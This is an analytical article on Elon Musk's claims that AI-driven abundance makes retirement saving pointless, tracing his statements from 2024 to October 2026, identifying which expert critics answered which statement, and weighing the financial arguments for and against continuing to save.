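# Financial advisers' answers to Elon Musk's claim that saving for retirement is pointless

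## What Musk wrote in October 2026 and what he had said before

In late October 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wrote on the social network X that saving for the distant future is pointless because very advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will bring abundance. In early November press reports quoted retirement planners, economists and technology experts who disagreed, although at least some of them were responding to a podcast remark he had made in January. The disagreement is partly about AI and partly about the older household finance problem of how much to give up now for an old age that nobody can foresee.

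### Retirement saving, and what Musk expects to replace it

People save for retirement because they still have bills to pay after their wages stop. Someone who expects to live twenty or thirty years after retiring has to set aside some of their pay for those years, and investing it gives it time to grow. In the United States, the usual way to do this is through a 401(k), a workplace retirement account with tax advantages. The employee contributes a share of each wage, the employer often adds money, and the savings typically go into funds of shares and bonds. Anyone who withdraws money before the age of 59½ usually pays a tax penalty, so for most households a 401(k) is a clear example of saving for the distant future.

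Most retired Americans also receive Social Security, the public pension funded mainly by a tax on current wages. It provides most of the income they would have without savings, and that income is not high. Terzo (2026), in *Elon Musk, Worth More Than $900 Billion, Says Saving for Retirement Is*, gives the average retired worker's benefit as $2,095 a month, which a cost-of-living increase will raise to $2,170 in 2027. Most people on Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, pay a standard premium of $202.90 a month, which would leave about $1,892 of the $2,095 for rent, food and everything else. Terzo also reports that only 36% of workers expect Social Security to be a major source of income, while 66% of retirees call it their primary one.

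Musk expects abundance to provide for people in retirement, as savings do now. By abundance he means that AI and robots make goods and services so cheap that nearly everyone can have what they want. It would come from superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, and from very large numbers of humanoid robots doing the physical work. He also speaks of a "universal high income", a generous income everyone would receive without working. The phrase plays on universal basic income, a regular and unconditional payment to each person, usually from the government. No universal high income programme exists anywhere, and Musk has changed his account of how one would work.

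### The post of 29 October

Musk's October post was a reply to an X user with the handle @battleangelviv, who had written about "justifying each of my questionable financial decisions" by the abundance to come. The user cautioned, "Don't be like, totally reckless", but said most of it "won't matter in a few years anyway". Musk answered that saving "money for the distant future is pointless" given "the advent of super intelligent abundance". Dellinger (2026), in *Elon Musk, a Guy Who Destroyed the Future for Millions, Advises You*, prints both messages in full.

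So the exchange began as something close to a joke about one person's spending. Musk took up the premise and left out the caution. He did not mention retirement, and he gave no date. Terzo's report has both, a headline about "saving for retirement" and a horizon of 10 to 20 years, and these seem to come from things Musk had said earlier. (Reading retirement into the post is fair enough, since that is what most people's long-term saving is for. The horizon is more of a stretch.)

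Terzo correctly dates the post to 29 October. *Elon Musk, Who is Hoarding Nearly a Trillion Dollars, Says Saving Money* (Landymore, 2026), published that Thursday afternoon, places it "early Thursday morning". *Elon Musk* (2026), from the Vietnamese news site VnExpress, gives the same date and reports more than 2.8 million views and 4,000 comments within a day. X builds the time of posting into each post's identifying number, and these numbers confirm the date. Musk posted at 2:05 a.m. Eastern time on 29 October, and the user posted at about 11:30 the evening before. Forbes put Musk's fortune at $916.8 billion that week, and one early commenter objected that people without money cannot talk as he does.

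### The earlier statements

Musk has talked about a universal high income since at least May 2024, though his early remarks were not about savings. At the Viva Technology conference in Paris that month, he predicted that "in a benign scenario" probably nobody would have a job and nobody would lack goods or services. He put the chance of that outcome at 80%, according to Fox Business' *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income' and make saving money*. In August 2025 he promised everyone "the best medical care, food, home, transport and everything else" in a post that Fortune (2025) quoted.

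On 19 November 2025, at the US-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington, Musk predicted that work would become optional. People would work because they liked it, as some grow vegetables in the backyard even though buying them is easier. He was vague about the timing: "I don't know what long term is, maybe it's 10, 20 years", as quoted in Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades* (2025). At the same event he brought up Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, science fiction about a society without money, and guessed that money "will stop being relevant" in the real world too, "if you go out long enough" and if AI and robotics keep improving. He gave no date for this, but the headline of Rogelberg (2026), *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be*, applies his estimate for work to money as well. Later that month, on the podcast *People by WTF*, he went a little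 further and said that "money disappears as a concept".

Musk brought up saving on 17 December 2025, after the investor Ray Dalio announced that he would follow Michael and Susan Dell in donating to "Trump accounts", new savings and investment accounts for newborns and young Americans. Musk replied on X that this was a nice gesture by the Dells, but that there would be "no poverty in the future and so no need to save money". He promised a universal high income but gave no date or conditions.

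The best-known remark came three weeks later, on the podcast *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis*, whose host is an entrepreneur and a fellow believer in abundance. The Singju Post (2026) published a transcript dated 6 January. Diamandis had been asking who will have the money to buy what companies make if robots do the work and company profits soar, and whether the government will tax the profits and hand them out. Instead of answering, Musk offered "one side recommendation", which was not to "worry about squirreling money away for retirement". Diamandis said, "Either we're not going to be here", and Musk finished the thought by saying that otherwise people wouldn't need the savings. He added that saving for retirement would be irrelevant "if any of the things that we've said are true".

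Earlier in the same conversation, Diamandis had asked how a universal high income would work. Musk admitted that he had not "got this all figured out". His best guess was that prices would fall because the output of goods and services would grow faster than the money supply, and he agreed with Diamandis that the idea was not about taxation and redistribution. Pavithran (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction* that by April 2026 Musk was instead recommending payments from the federal government as the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. He still called this universal high income, but unlike falling prices, federal payments would need a new law.

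In July 2026 Musk finally put a year on his forecast about money. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, asked him what the world would look like in ten years, and later how his companies would then earn anything. "Money won't matter in 2036", he replied, according to the transcript, *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). He reasoned that people want money for goods and services, and that robots and AI would supply more of both than anyone could consume. He called abundance "the most likely outcome" but said a pandemic or a war could derail it. When Minton Beddoes reminded him that he had once put the chance of robots wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%, he agreed that the risk was "not zero" and said he had decided to look on the bright side.

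Musk also spoke to his biographer Walter Isaacson in early August for an episode of the podcast *The Builders*, which aired on 20 October, nine days before the October post. Kommersant's *ИИ без гроша в кармане* (2026) reports that he repeated his call to give up long-term retirement saving, again over a horizon of 10 to 20 years. VnExpress quotes him from the same episode as saying that traditional money would still exist but would no longer be important, which is milder than money disappearing as a concept.

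### What differs between them

Much of the coverage treated these remarks as interchangeable. Musk described the same eventual outcome in all of them, but they differ in the date, in whether he was predicting something or telling people what to do, and in what he said would have to be true first.

| Date and place | Claim | Forecast or advice | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025, US-Saudi forum | Work becomes optional; money stops being relevant | Forecast | Work: perhaps 10 to 20 years. Money: no date | AI and robotics keep improving |
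| 17 December 2025, reply to Dalio | No poverty, so no need to save | Forecast, with advice implied | None | None |
| January 2026, *Moonshots* | Don't worry about saving for retirement | Advice | 10 or 20 years | "If any of the things that we've said are true" |
| July 2026, The Economist | Money won't matter | Forecast | 2036 | No world war or similar disaster |
| 29 October 2026, X | Saving for the distant future is pointless | Forecast in form, advice in context | "Distant future" | None |

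Musk's timetable has different implications for people of different ages. Someone who is 30 in 2026 and plans to retire at 67 will do so in 2063, long after any date Musk has named. Someone who is 60 will retire in 2033. When Minton Beddoes pushed him on how his companies would make money, Musk conceded that "between now and then you'll need money, sure". So on his July timetable the 60-year-old still needs savings for at least the first few years of retirement, and the October post, which refers to the "distant future", doesn't contradict that.

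Even the time frame Musk gave in January is in some doubt. The Singju Post's transcript puts a full stop after "retirement" and starts a new sentence: "In like 10 or 20 years it won't matter." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant because AI is going*, and Dellinger both run the words together, so that Musk tells people not to worry about "retirement in 10 or 20 years". The transcript's version has him naming the time by which nobody's savings will matter, while the other has him talking to people who are now roughly 45 to 60, so a 25-year-old could reasonably think the advice was meant for someone else. The spoken words alone don't settle which is right, but the transcript's version fits the conversation better, since the three men had been discussing when abundance would arrive and not who was about to retire. Pavithran, who follows the version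 without the full stop, concludes that Musk gave no date at all.

A person can believe that money will probably stop mattering and still save in case it doesn't. Musk's own 2024 figure left a one-in-five chance of some other outcome, and whether a household should save depends heavily on what would happen to it in that case. He did not discuss this in January or in October. He did tell Diamandis that a mistaken optimist has a better quality of life than a pessimist who turns out to be right. That may be a sound rule for one's mood, but applied to a pension it ignores the risk of reaching retirement without enough savings.

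Taken literally, Musk's January condition, "any of the things that we've said", is a very weak test, because the three men had said a great many things and some of them imply a greater need to save. Musk had agreed, for example, that a significant increase in the human lifespan was probably coming. If only that prediction came true, people would face longer retirements and would need to save more. He presumably meant that nobody will need a pension pot if the general picture is right. That claim is hard to dispute but uninformative, since a world in which everyone can have whatever they want is by definition one in which nobody needs savings. His case against saving therefore depends on whether that world arrives.

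Musk's October post dropped the "if" from his January remark. He was answering someone who was talking about money they were spending now, so the post reads more naturally as saying that abundance is coming and that people can already act on it. But "with the advent of" could also mean "once it arrives", in which case the post repeats the January remark in fewer words. Some of the press had dropped the condition before Musk did. Pavithran points out that the January advice was conditional, but Quiroz-Gutierrez leaves the condition out, and Dellinger quotes only the second half of the sentence: "Saving for retirement will be irrelevant."

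## Who answered Musk, and which statement they were answering

Two press reports of 2 November 2026, four days after Musk's post, gave the impression that financial experts had answered it. One reused quotations, at least five months old, from advisers who had been replying to the January podcast. The other probably reused older material too, though that is harder to establish.

### The two reports of 2 November

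Noude (2026) wrote the first report, *Retraite : Elon Musk dit d’arrêter d’épargner*, for La Nouvelle Tribune, a French-language paper in Benin. According to its headline, American financial experts had replied that Musk's advice was dangerous. The article mentions only the podcast, though anyone who had seen the October post in the news that week would naturally assume from the headline that the experts were replying to the post. The article credits the experts' words to a column by the journalist Kerry Hannon at Yahoo Finance, which it dates to 5 May 2026.

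Hannon spoke to three people who work in the retirement business. Conor Kelly, a partner and senior financial adviser at the American firm Prime Capital Financial, thought that abundance would increase the value of scarce things, such as property. Dan Galli, a certified financial planner in Norwell, Massachusetts, remembered futuristic promises from his childhood that had come only partly true. Pam Krueger, the founder of Wealthramp, which refers people to financial advisers, asked why, if she believed Musk, she shouldn't empty her 401(k) and spend it now.

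Kelly's firm, Prime Capital Financial, has put the opening of the column on its website, which confirms that Hannon was writing about the podcast. Hannon writes that Musk "recently" made his comment about squirreling money away, but 5 May was four months after he made it. The column may therefore have first appeared earlier in the year, and 5 May may be the date of an update or reissue. Either way, the three advisers spoke long before the October post.

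The website also gives some of Kelly's words in the original English. (Noude's quotations are in French, so any English version of Krueger's words taken from that article is a translation of a translation.) Kelly said that people have always had some form of money and that it is "hard to imagine money simply disappearing in our near-term future". "Near-term" is a reasonable answer to a claim about 10 or 20 years, but a much weaker one to the October post, which was about the "distant future". Kelly may well have chosen different words to answer that post.

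The second report, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, Worth $868.5b, Claims Saving Money Is 'Pointless' in AI Future* (2026), came out that evening. It reported that Musk had "renewed his claim" and that seven financial and technology experts were warning workers to keep planning for retirement. Business Insider had interviewed seven experts about the podcast remark in January. They included Geoffrey Sanzenbacher and Alicia Munnell, retirement economists at Boston College; Ekaterina Abramova, an academic at London Business School; John Nosta, who writes about technology and innovation; and James Ransom, a researcher at University College London.

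These may well be the same seven people, since the number and the unusual mixture of retirement specialists and technology commentators both match. But this is unconfirmed, and the matching number could be a coincidence. If they are the same people, IBTimes UK set ten-month-old answers beside a four-day-old post. Otherwise, they could be the only group of experts who answered the post itself.

### Other replies to the podcast

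Most of the remaining expert criticism also dates from the weeks after the podcast. Allison Schrager, an economist and Bloomberg columnist, published an early reply, *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (Schrager, 2026), on 27 January. She describes herself as an AI optimist who has bet on American growth through an index fund, a fund that holds shares in a whole market, but she argues that AI cannot suspend the basic laws of economics.

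The Pension Research Council's *Why Optimism Isn't a Retirement Strategy* followed on 10 February. The council is a research centre at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. Its post summarises an account that Wharton professor Olivia S. Mitchell gave the trade paper Pensions & Investments, in which she said Musk's advice was risky and could damage people's finances.

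Two more replies came from people who run financial businesses. In GOBankingRates' *Elon Musk Says You Don’t Need To Worry About Saving for Retirement*, Nicholas Juhle, chief investment officer of the American wealth manager Greenleaf Trust, called the remark "irresponsible". GOBankingRates' *Elon Musk Claims AI Will End Retirement Saving* gave the view of Adam Bergman, who founded IRA Financial, which sells retirement accounts. A Fox News opinion columnist called Musk's remark "reckless advice" for ordinary Americans, who don't have his billions to fall back on.

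The same comments appear in several places, so these replies are easy to overcount. Greenleaf Trust's *Elon Musk Says You Don’t Need To Worry About Saving for Retirement* (2026), which has the same title as the GOBankingRates article, announced on 11 February that Juhle had given his comments to Yahoo Finance. A reader who saw both could mistake them for two interviews. Other early articles added no named expert. HousingWire, a trade publication for the mortgage industry, took Musk's vision of abundance from Business Insider's report and attributed the objections to unnamed "critics". It supported those objections with survey findings, including one from Boston College that 83% of retirees face unexpected costs, averaging about $6,000 a year.

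### Who answered the October post

The people known to have answered the October post were journalists. Terzo, a writer and editor at the financial news site 24/7 Wall St., published a reply about ten hours after Musk posted. Besides citing benefit figures, Terzo argues that the age at which someone claims Social Security matters more than any AI forecast, because claiming at 70 instead of 62 raises the monthly payment by $1,080 for life. That is useful to a person in their early sixties, but not much help to a 30-year-old wondering whether to believe Musk.

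Dellinger, at the technology site Gizmodo, asked why Musk had recently been so worried about the national debt and federal "waste" if limitless money was on its way. Musk had given an answer of sorts nine days before the post. iProUP's *Elon Musk dice que ahorrar para la jubilación no tiene sentido* (2026) quotes him from the Isaacson podcast as saying that only AI and robots will solve the national debt, and that trying to save won't. He is at least applying the same idea to the government as to households. The quote doesn't show whether he believed this when he was cutting federal spending, but that doesn't affect whether anyone should pay into a pension.

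iProUP, an Argentine business site, makes a more useful observation about the post, which is that Musk did not explain how the abundance would get to households. It goes on to advise readers against giving up on saving. Its sister site was looser with the two statements. The headline of iProfesional's *Elon Musk dijo que no tiene sentido ahorrar para la jubilación* (2026) takes the claim that saving makes no sense from October and follows it with "No importará" ("It won't matter"), which he said in January.

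The latest of these replies may be the most considered. On 29 November Justin Varghese, who edits personal finance coverage at the Dubai newspaper Gulf News, responded to Musk's general vision in a column, *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?* Varghese argued that changes in a person's pay and biggest bills matter more than cheaper services.

No financial adviser or economist named in this coverage is known to have answered the October post. Some advisers surely discussed it with clients or on social media, but the named experts' comments that circulated in November dated from months earlier.

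| Name | Occupation | Date | Outlet | Statement answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Sanzenbacher | Economist, Boston College | January 2026 | Business Insider | January podcast |
| Alicia Munnell | Economist, Boston College | January 2026 | Business Insider | January podcast |
| Ekaterina Abramova | Academic, London Business School | January 2026 | Business Insider | January podcast |
| John Nosta | Writer on technology | January 2026 | Business Insider | January podcast |
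| James Ransom | Researcher, University College London | January 2026 | Business Insider | January podcast |
| Allison Schrager | Economist and columnist | 27 January 2026 | Bloomberg | January podcast |
| Olivia S. Mitchell | Professor, Wharton School | By 10 February 2026 | Pensions & Investments, via the Pension Research Council | January podcast, judging by the date |
| Nicholas Juhle | Chief investment officer, Greenleaf Trust | By 11 February 2026 | GOBankingRates and Yahoo Finance | January podcast |
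| Adam Bergman | Founder, IRA Financial | 2026 | GOBankingRates | January podcast |
| Conor Kelly | Adviser, Prime Capital Financial | By 5 May 2026 | Yahoo Finance, via Noude | January podcast |
| Dan Galli | Certified financial planner | By 5 May 2026 | Yahoo Finance, via Noude | January podcast |
| Pam Krueger | Founder, Wealthramp | By 5 May 2026 | Yahoo Finance, via Noude | January podcast |
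| Gerelyn Terzo | Journalist | 29 October 2026 | 24/7 Wall St. | October post |
| AJ Dellinger | Journalist | 30 October 2026 | Gizmodo | October post |
| Justin Varghese | Personal finance editor | 29 November 2026 | Gulf News | Musk's general forecast |

The dates don't matter much for many of the arguments, because Musk forecast the same abundance in October as in January, and a good reason to distrust the forecast is still good ten months later. They matter more for judgements about how likely or how near abundance is, because AI improved a good deal over the year and an expert might give different odds in November. They also matter for objections about who would pay, since the January experts spoke before Musk came to support federal payments.

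### Who called the advice "dangerous"

The word "dangerous" comes from headlines and one financial writer. None of the advisers or economists in the table is on record as using it. La Nouvelle Tribune uses it only in its headline. The closest statements from advisers in that article are Kelly's warning that building one's future on a world without money is a big gamble and Galli's that planning for nothing can end in failure.

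An earlier headline had used "dangerous" in much the same way. The headline of Moneywise's *Musk says saving for retirement ‘won’t matter’ in 10 or 20 years* ends by promising to explain why this is "dangerous advice", but the article names no expert who thinks so, and its text goes no further than "very misleading if taken at face value". A very similar article, Money.ca's *Elon Musk says saving for retirement ‘won’t matter’*, has "risky advice" instead. The choice between the two words looks like an editor's decision and is not evidence of how alarmed any adviser was. The exception is a Barchart article, whose writer says in the text that this is "a pretty dangerous idea to take at face value" for someone planning their future.

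The named critics used milder or at least different words. Juhle's was "irresponsible", while the Pension Research Council used "risky" to summarise Mitchell's view, as GOBankingRates did for Bergman's. "Irresponsible" criticises Musk for making the claim, and "risky" refers to the danger for people who follow his advice. Someone could accept either criticism without thinking the forecast is false. Moneywise explains the worry behind them. Musk was describing a theoretical future economy, but he is influential enough that people might hear permission to put off saving or pass up employer contributions, which would harm them well before anyone could find out whether he was right.

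### Who earns money from other people's saving

Kelly, Galli, Krueger, Juhle and Bergman all work in businesses that depend on people having savings or wanting help with them. Many advisers charge a percentage of the money they manage, often around 1% a year. If a client invested $10,000 a year for 20 years and earned 5% a year after inflation, the account would grow to about $330,000, and a 1% fee would then bring in about $3,300 a year. The adviser would not earn that income if the client listened to Musk and didn't save.

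Being quoted against Musk is also good publicity. Prime Capital Financial's extract from the column stops right after Kelly's quotation, and Greenleaf Trust announced Juhle's comments on its own site. IRA Financial went further and published a rebuttal, *Why Elon Musk Is Wrong About Retirement*. The press has a financial stake as well. Terzo's article carries a sponsor's link to a free guide to retirement income, and the site discloses that it may earn money from such links.

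Advisers' incentive to recommend saving is less direct than it looks. Contributions to a 401(k) usually go into funds chosen by the employer's plan, so a personal adviser who tells a client to keep contributing may earn nothing from it until the client changes jobs or retires and moves the money, which can take years. IRA Financial has about as clear a stake as anyone here, yet it explains Musk's reasoning more carefully than most of the news coverage, including why he expects production costs to fall and how a generous universal income differs from a basic one. Kelly describes himself as a Musk fan.

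The advisers' financial interest makes their unanimous advice to save very weak evidence about Musk's forecast. An adviser who privately thought Musk was right would have a reason not to tell a reporter, and few clients would stay with an adviser who told them to stop saving. We should therefore expect advisers to recommend saving whether or not abundance is coming. Their interest also weakens claims that rest mainly on the speaker's authority, such as Kelly's statement that a world without money is hard to imagine. It doesn't weaken claims that other people can check, such as Krueger's claim that a saver who turns out not to need the money is merely better prepared.

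Fees can't be the whole explanation for the criticism, because Sanzenbacher, Munnell and Mitchell are academics whose salaries don't rise when people put more into their 401(k)s. Still, they aren't perfectly detached. They have spent much of their careers on the problem of people saving too little, and the Pension Research Council's institutional members have included large asset managers. Schrager disclosed that she has a stake in American companies' success, so she would profit from much of what Musk predicts, but she still disagrees with him about saving.

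Their expertise also differs. A retirement economist knows a lot about what happens to people who reach 67 with nothing, but has no special knowledge of when superintelligence will arrive. The technology commentators on Business Insider's list have expertise closer to that second question, and Musk's is closer still, but he has a larger financial interest than anyone in the table. Tesla is developing humanoid robots, and its shares are worth more if investors believe that robots will soon do most of the world's work. Anyone who dismisses the advisers' arguments because they earn fees would also have to dismiss Musk's because he owns Tesla shares.

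## The case that saving will not matter

Musk has never set out his case against saving from beginning to end. Pieced together from his remarks since 2024, the fullest version goes like this:

1. AI and robots will do nearly all work better than people can.
2. The cost of goods, housing and care will collapse as a result.
3. The output will reach everyone, including people who own nothing.
4. All this will happen before today's workers retire.
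5. Money they put aside now will therefore buy almost nothing they would otherwise lack.

Musk's conclusion follows if his premises are true. He gives reasons to expect better machines and lower prices, but he mostly asserts that everyone will share in the output and that it will come soon enough.

### Better machines and lower prices

In January 2026 Musk estimated that AI could already do "probably half or more" of the jobs that don't involve physical work, which he called "shaping atoms". Quiroz-Gutierrez also quotes his prediction that AI will surpass "the intelligence of all humans combined" by 2030. In July Musk told The Economist that AI would be better than people at any job, except perhaps being human.

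But by Musk's own figures, AI without robots would not bring abundance. *马斯克：人类在ASI面前是黑猩猩，未来所有钱和工作都将清零！*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that he said in the Isaacson interview that purely digital superintelligence would raise the world's output by 20% to 30% at most, or about $30 trillion a year. An economy growing at 2% a year adds that much in roughly 9 to 13 years, and a decade of ordinary growth has never made pensions unnecessary. The rest has to come from robots. Once they can do physical work and draw on resources in space, the economy would eventually grow a million-fold, according to the same article. So the "super intelligent abundance" of the October post is mainly a forecast about robots, and progress in software is only partial evidence for it.

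Musk does have an argument for why growth could be so large, and it concerns energy. On the January podcast he calculated that capturing a millionth of the sun's output would give more than a thousand times the energy that people could ever produce on Earth. But he also said, in The Singju Post's transcript, that we are "very, very, very far" from capturing even a billionth. That makes it hard to see a million-fold economy arriving by 2036. (His case against saving doesn't need one. A tenfold increase would transform most people's retirement if they got a fair share of it.)

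Prices would fall because wages are part of the cost of almost everything, and robots don't draw wages. Musk said in June that AI and robots would make so much that "they'll run out of things to do for humans" (Rogelberg, 2026). He had already warned in November 2025 that the extra output would probably cause significant deflation, a general fall in prices (Fortune, 2026).

Musk goes into the most detail about medical care, one of the largest costs of old age. He told Diamandis that good surgeons are scarce because they take so long to train, and that even good ones make mistakes. He predicted that by 2030 there would "probably be more Optimus robots that are great surgeons" than there are human surgeons (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Optimus is Tesla's humanoid robot. He expected the care to be better than the US president gets today.

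Musk says much less about housing. Robots could make houses cheap to build, but much of the price of a house in an expensive city is the land, and robots can't make more land where people want to live. He also told Diamandis that the future currency "will essentially just be wattage". If energy stays scarce enough to serve as money, people could still have a reason to save it or to own the things that produce it.

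### Whether everyone gets a share, and when

Falling prices alone would make savings more useful. If prices fell by 90%, $100,000 in savings would buy what $1 million buys today, but a retired person with no savings or income still couldn't buy anything. Musk's conclusion therefore depends on people receiving goods and services whether or not they have saved.

Musk has promised this several times without arguing for it. In December 2025 he said there would be no poverty, and in January he promised a "universal 'you can have whatever you want' income". In April he was more specific about who would provide the money, proposing payments from the federal government. Pavithran reports Musk's view that rising productivity could support the payments without necessarily causing inflation, but notes that it remains unclear how large they would be and how they would be funded.

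There is a better argument for this premise than Musk's. Social Security costs about 5% of US output. If output grew tenfold, 0.5% of it would pay for the same benefits, and 5% would pay for benefits ten times as large. Voters and companies that would fight a large transfer today might accept one that cost them so little. The transfer would still require a law, and the investor Vinod Khosla attaches a political condition to his similar forecast.

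Musk gives little reason for his dates except that progress will continue. On Katie Miller's podcast on 9 December 2025, he said AI and robots would provide everything anyone could want, "assuming the current trend" continues, "which seems likely" (quoted in Soap Central's *Says the guy with half a trillion*). However, his prediction for 2036 could come true 25 years late and still make a pension unnecessary for a young worker who retires in 2063.

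### The cost of saving for nothing

Someone could accept all this and still save because, as Krueger roughly told Yahoo Finance, having money you turn out not to need does no harm. But building up those savings means going without things you could otherwise have had.

A 30-year-old who earns $60,000 and saves 10% of it will have given up $222,000 of spending in today's money by the age of 67, if their pay only keeps up with inflation. That could have paid for a deposit on a home, or a year off with a new baby. Abundance at 67 would not let them go back and have those things when they were young. This is the best reason to act on Musk's forecast as well as believe it, although he has not made the argument himself.

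Saving looks less worthwhile to someone who thinks abundance is likely. A dollar invested at 30 that earns 5% a year after inflation grows to about $6 by 67. In 2024, Musk estimated an 80% chance of a future in which nobody lacks anything. Someone who accepts that figure, and expects that future to arrive before they retire, sees a one-in-five chance of needing the $6. On average, they can expect about $1.20 of useful money from the dollar, which is a poor reward for waiting 37 years.

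The main weakness of this calculation is that it treats every dollar as equally valuable. A dollar matters far more to a 67-year-old with no other money than to a 30-year-old with a salary, so even a one-in-five chance of needing the money can justify saving some. That doesn't mean someone who believes Musk should save as much as someone who doesn't.

### What Scott Bessent agreed to

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, is the most senior official to side with Musk. On 27 July 2026 the Fox News host Sean Hannity asked him whether he agreed with Musk that AI would make people rich enough to do without retirement savings. Bessent answered, "I do, but I think I would change the timeline". He spent most of the rest of his answer praising Musk, whom he called "normally early" and "so far ahead of the curve". He also said "we are building this incredible economy that we can't even imagine",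 and added that a quarter of the jobs in 2026 did not exist in 2000. Raw Story's *Bessent says Americans won't need retirement savings* (2026) quotes the answer but only paraphrases Hannity's question, so it is not certain exactly what "I do" referred to.

Bessent seems to have endorsed Musk's forecast but not his advice. He said he believed the forecast, though he expects abundance later than Musk does and did not say how much later. He did not suggest that anyone should stop saving. The delay matters because someone who retires in 2045 will need savings if abundance comes in 2055.

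It isn't clear that Bessent endorsed the whole forecast either. New jobs replace old ones in an ordinary growing economy, whereas Musk expects work to become optional. Bessent had rejected that idea eight months earlier, saying "I think there's always going to be work" (Bose, 2025, *Bessent Disagrees With Musk’s ‘Optional Work’ Future*). He may have changed his mind or been agreeing with a vaguer claim, such as that AI will make Americans much richer.

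Bessent's own policies encourage people to invest for the long term. A month before the Hannity interview, he was promoting a push to put every American in the stock market, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Scott Bessent calls Mamdani ‘leader of the Democratic Party’*. Two months after the interview, the Treasury automatically created Trump accounts for more than 60 million children. Brown (2026), in *Bessent compares Trump Accounts to the GI Bill*, reports that he called them the "most important benefit for young people" since the GI Bill, which helped Second World War veterans study and buy homes. He also expects employers to contribute to the accounts much as they do to a 401(k).

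The accounts are partly meant for retirement. In July 2025 Bessent imagined them growing until people had "hundreds of thousands of dollars for your retirement", as quoted in Axios' *Treasury Secretary Bessent under fire over Social Security comments* (2025). A child born in 2026 will turn 67 in 2093, so Bessent's running of the programme suggests that he does not think saving for the distant future is pointless.

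Raw Story's *'Delusional': Elon Musk's latest vow bashed as pie in the sky* (2026), published four days after the interview, found no senator who agreed with Musk. Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska and one of the richest members of Congress, recommended that Americans "still plan for retirement" using their retirement accounts. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, was at the Capitol that week and said "I don't think that's right." Altman's disagreement is more telling than the senators' because he knows what the leading AI systems can do and has a commercial interest in people expecting great things from them.

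### The argument from extinction

Musk has also argued that money will stop mattering even if AI goes badly. In December 2025 the cartoonist Scott Adams asked on X whether money would still have value when the children with Trump accounts turned 18, which will be in 2043 for a baby born that year. Musk replied that civilisation would "either be gone or AI/robotics will eliminate scarcity", and that "money won't matter" either way. Diamandis made the same point on the January podcast when he said "Either we're not going to be here".

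Nate Soares has stopped paying into his 401(k) because he puts the odds of AI ending humanity above 50%, according to Esposito in *A former Google engineer is so sure AI will destroy humanity*. Soares, a former Google and Microsoft engineer, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit focused on the dangers of advanced AI, and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The article came out on 29 October 2026, the same day as Musk's post.

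Soares's reason for not saving does not depend on abundance. If nobody is alive to spend the money, it doesn't matter what a house will cost, whether robots can do surgery or whether Congress will pass a universal high income. His argument holds if the chance is high enough that the disaster comes before he would have used his savings. People already reason this way about their own deaths. Someone with a terminal illness, for example, has little reason to put money into a pension.

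It is less obvious how high the chance has to be. At 50%, the dollar that grows to $6 would still bring $3 of useful money on average, which most people would call a decent investment. So Soares must either think the odds are well above half (which "above 50%" allows) or doubt that savings would be much use in the futures where humanity survives. His decision shows that he means what he says, since he will be poorer in old age if he is wrong. Musk can't show this in the same way, because saving for retirement would make no difference to someone with $900 billion.

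The two halves of the "either way" argument are stronger together. Savings matter only if humanity survives and abundance fails to reach people before they retire. Musk has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20% and the chance of the benign outcome at 80%, which leaves at most a 10% chance of needing a pension. The dollar invested at 30 would then bring at most 60 cents of useful money on average, less than the dollar invested. He gave those figures on different occasions and tied neither to anyone's retirement date, so they are only a rough guide to what he thinks. But they suggest he sees little chance of the future that worries financial advisers, in which AI makes some people very rich while pensioners still have to pay rent.

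### The years in between

People who stop saving because they expect abundance or extinction are assuming that their wages will support them until it comes. Musk has given reasons to doubt this. When Diamandis asked how to reach universal high income instead of social unrest, Musk answered "Why not both?" and called that his prediction, because "there's going to be so much change". If AI takes someone's job several years before the government starts paying a universal high income, or several years before AI kills everyone, they will need something to live on in the meantime.

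People also can't count on the government to fill the gap. Musk has said that without AI and robots the United States is "1,000% going to go bankrupt", and that the country needs enough time to build them first. The trustees of Social Security project that its main trust fund will run out in 2032, according to Raw Story's report on the Hannity interview. Unless Congress acts, benefits would then automatically fall by 22%, four years before the date when Musk says money won't matter.

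Someone who lost their job to AI in 2030 and waited until 2036 for money to stop mattering would need to cover six years of living costs, or $240,000 at $40,000 a year. In a Federal Reserve survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, only 55% of American adults had set aside enough for three months.

A 401(k) is not an ideal place to keep this money, because most withdrawals before 59½ carry a penalty. People who expect either abundance or extinction may therefore have a good reason to hold more of their savings in an ordinary account that they can draw on at 45. That doesn't justify spending the money now. It is also consistent with what Soares has done, since a person can stop paying into a 401(k) and still have savings elsewhere.

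## The first reason to keep saving: the forecast may be wrong and lost years cannot be recovered

Anyone deciding whether to act on Musk's forecast can be wrong in either direction. If abundance arrives, people who saved will have gone without things they could have had in their thirties and forties. If it doesn't, people who spent the money will have to live on Social Security when few of them can still earn enough to make up for it. A smaller house for thirty years is a real loss, but most people would prefer it to twenty years of poverty at the end of their lives. Several of the people who answered Musk relied on this difference, which requires no knowledge of AI to accept.

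### The advisers' versions

Krueger asked why she shouldn't empty her 401(k) now. Her answer, in Noude's account, was that neither she nor her readers are Elon Musk, who can be wrong about 2036 without going short of anything. Krueger accepted that AI and automation are already lowering some costs, but she wouldn't base her own saving on that. She thought a cheaper future would only leave a saver better prepared.

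Emptying a 401(k) is also a more drastic step than Musk recommended. An unmarried 45-year-old who earns $60,000 and withdraws $100,000 would pay a $10,000 penalty and roughly $22,000 in federal income tax. They couldn't put the money back all at once if they changed their mind, because the law caps yearly contributions. So someone half persuaded by Musk has a much better case for pausing contributions than for cashing out.

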